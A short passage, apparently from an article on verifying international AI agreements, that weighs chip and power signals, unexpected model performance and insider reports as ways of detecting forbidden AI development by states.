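The first two signs are the most useful for detecting a large project, because such a project needs chips and power. Either sign would justify a visit even if the state had an explanation. A model that performs better than expected from its declared operations is good evidence that someone has used a forbidden method, but only a careless state would submit such a model for testing.

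None of these signs would reliably expose a small team working from a saved copy of a model on a few dozen chips. To detect such a team, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on members who come to fear what they are building and report it.
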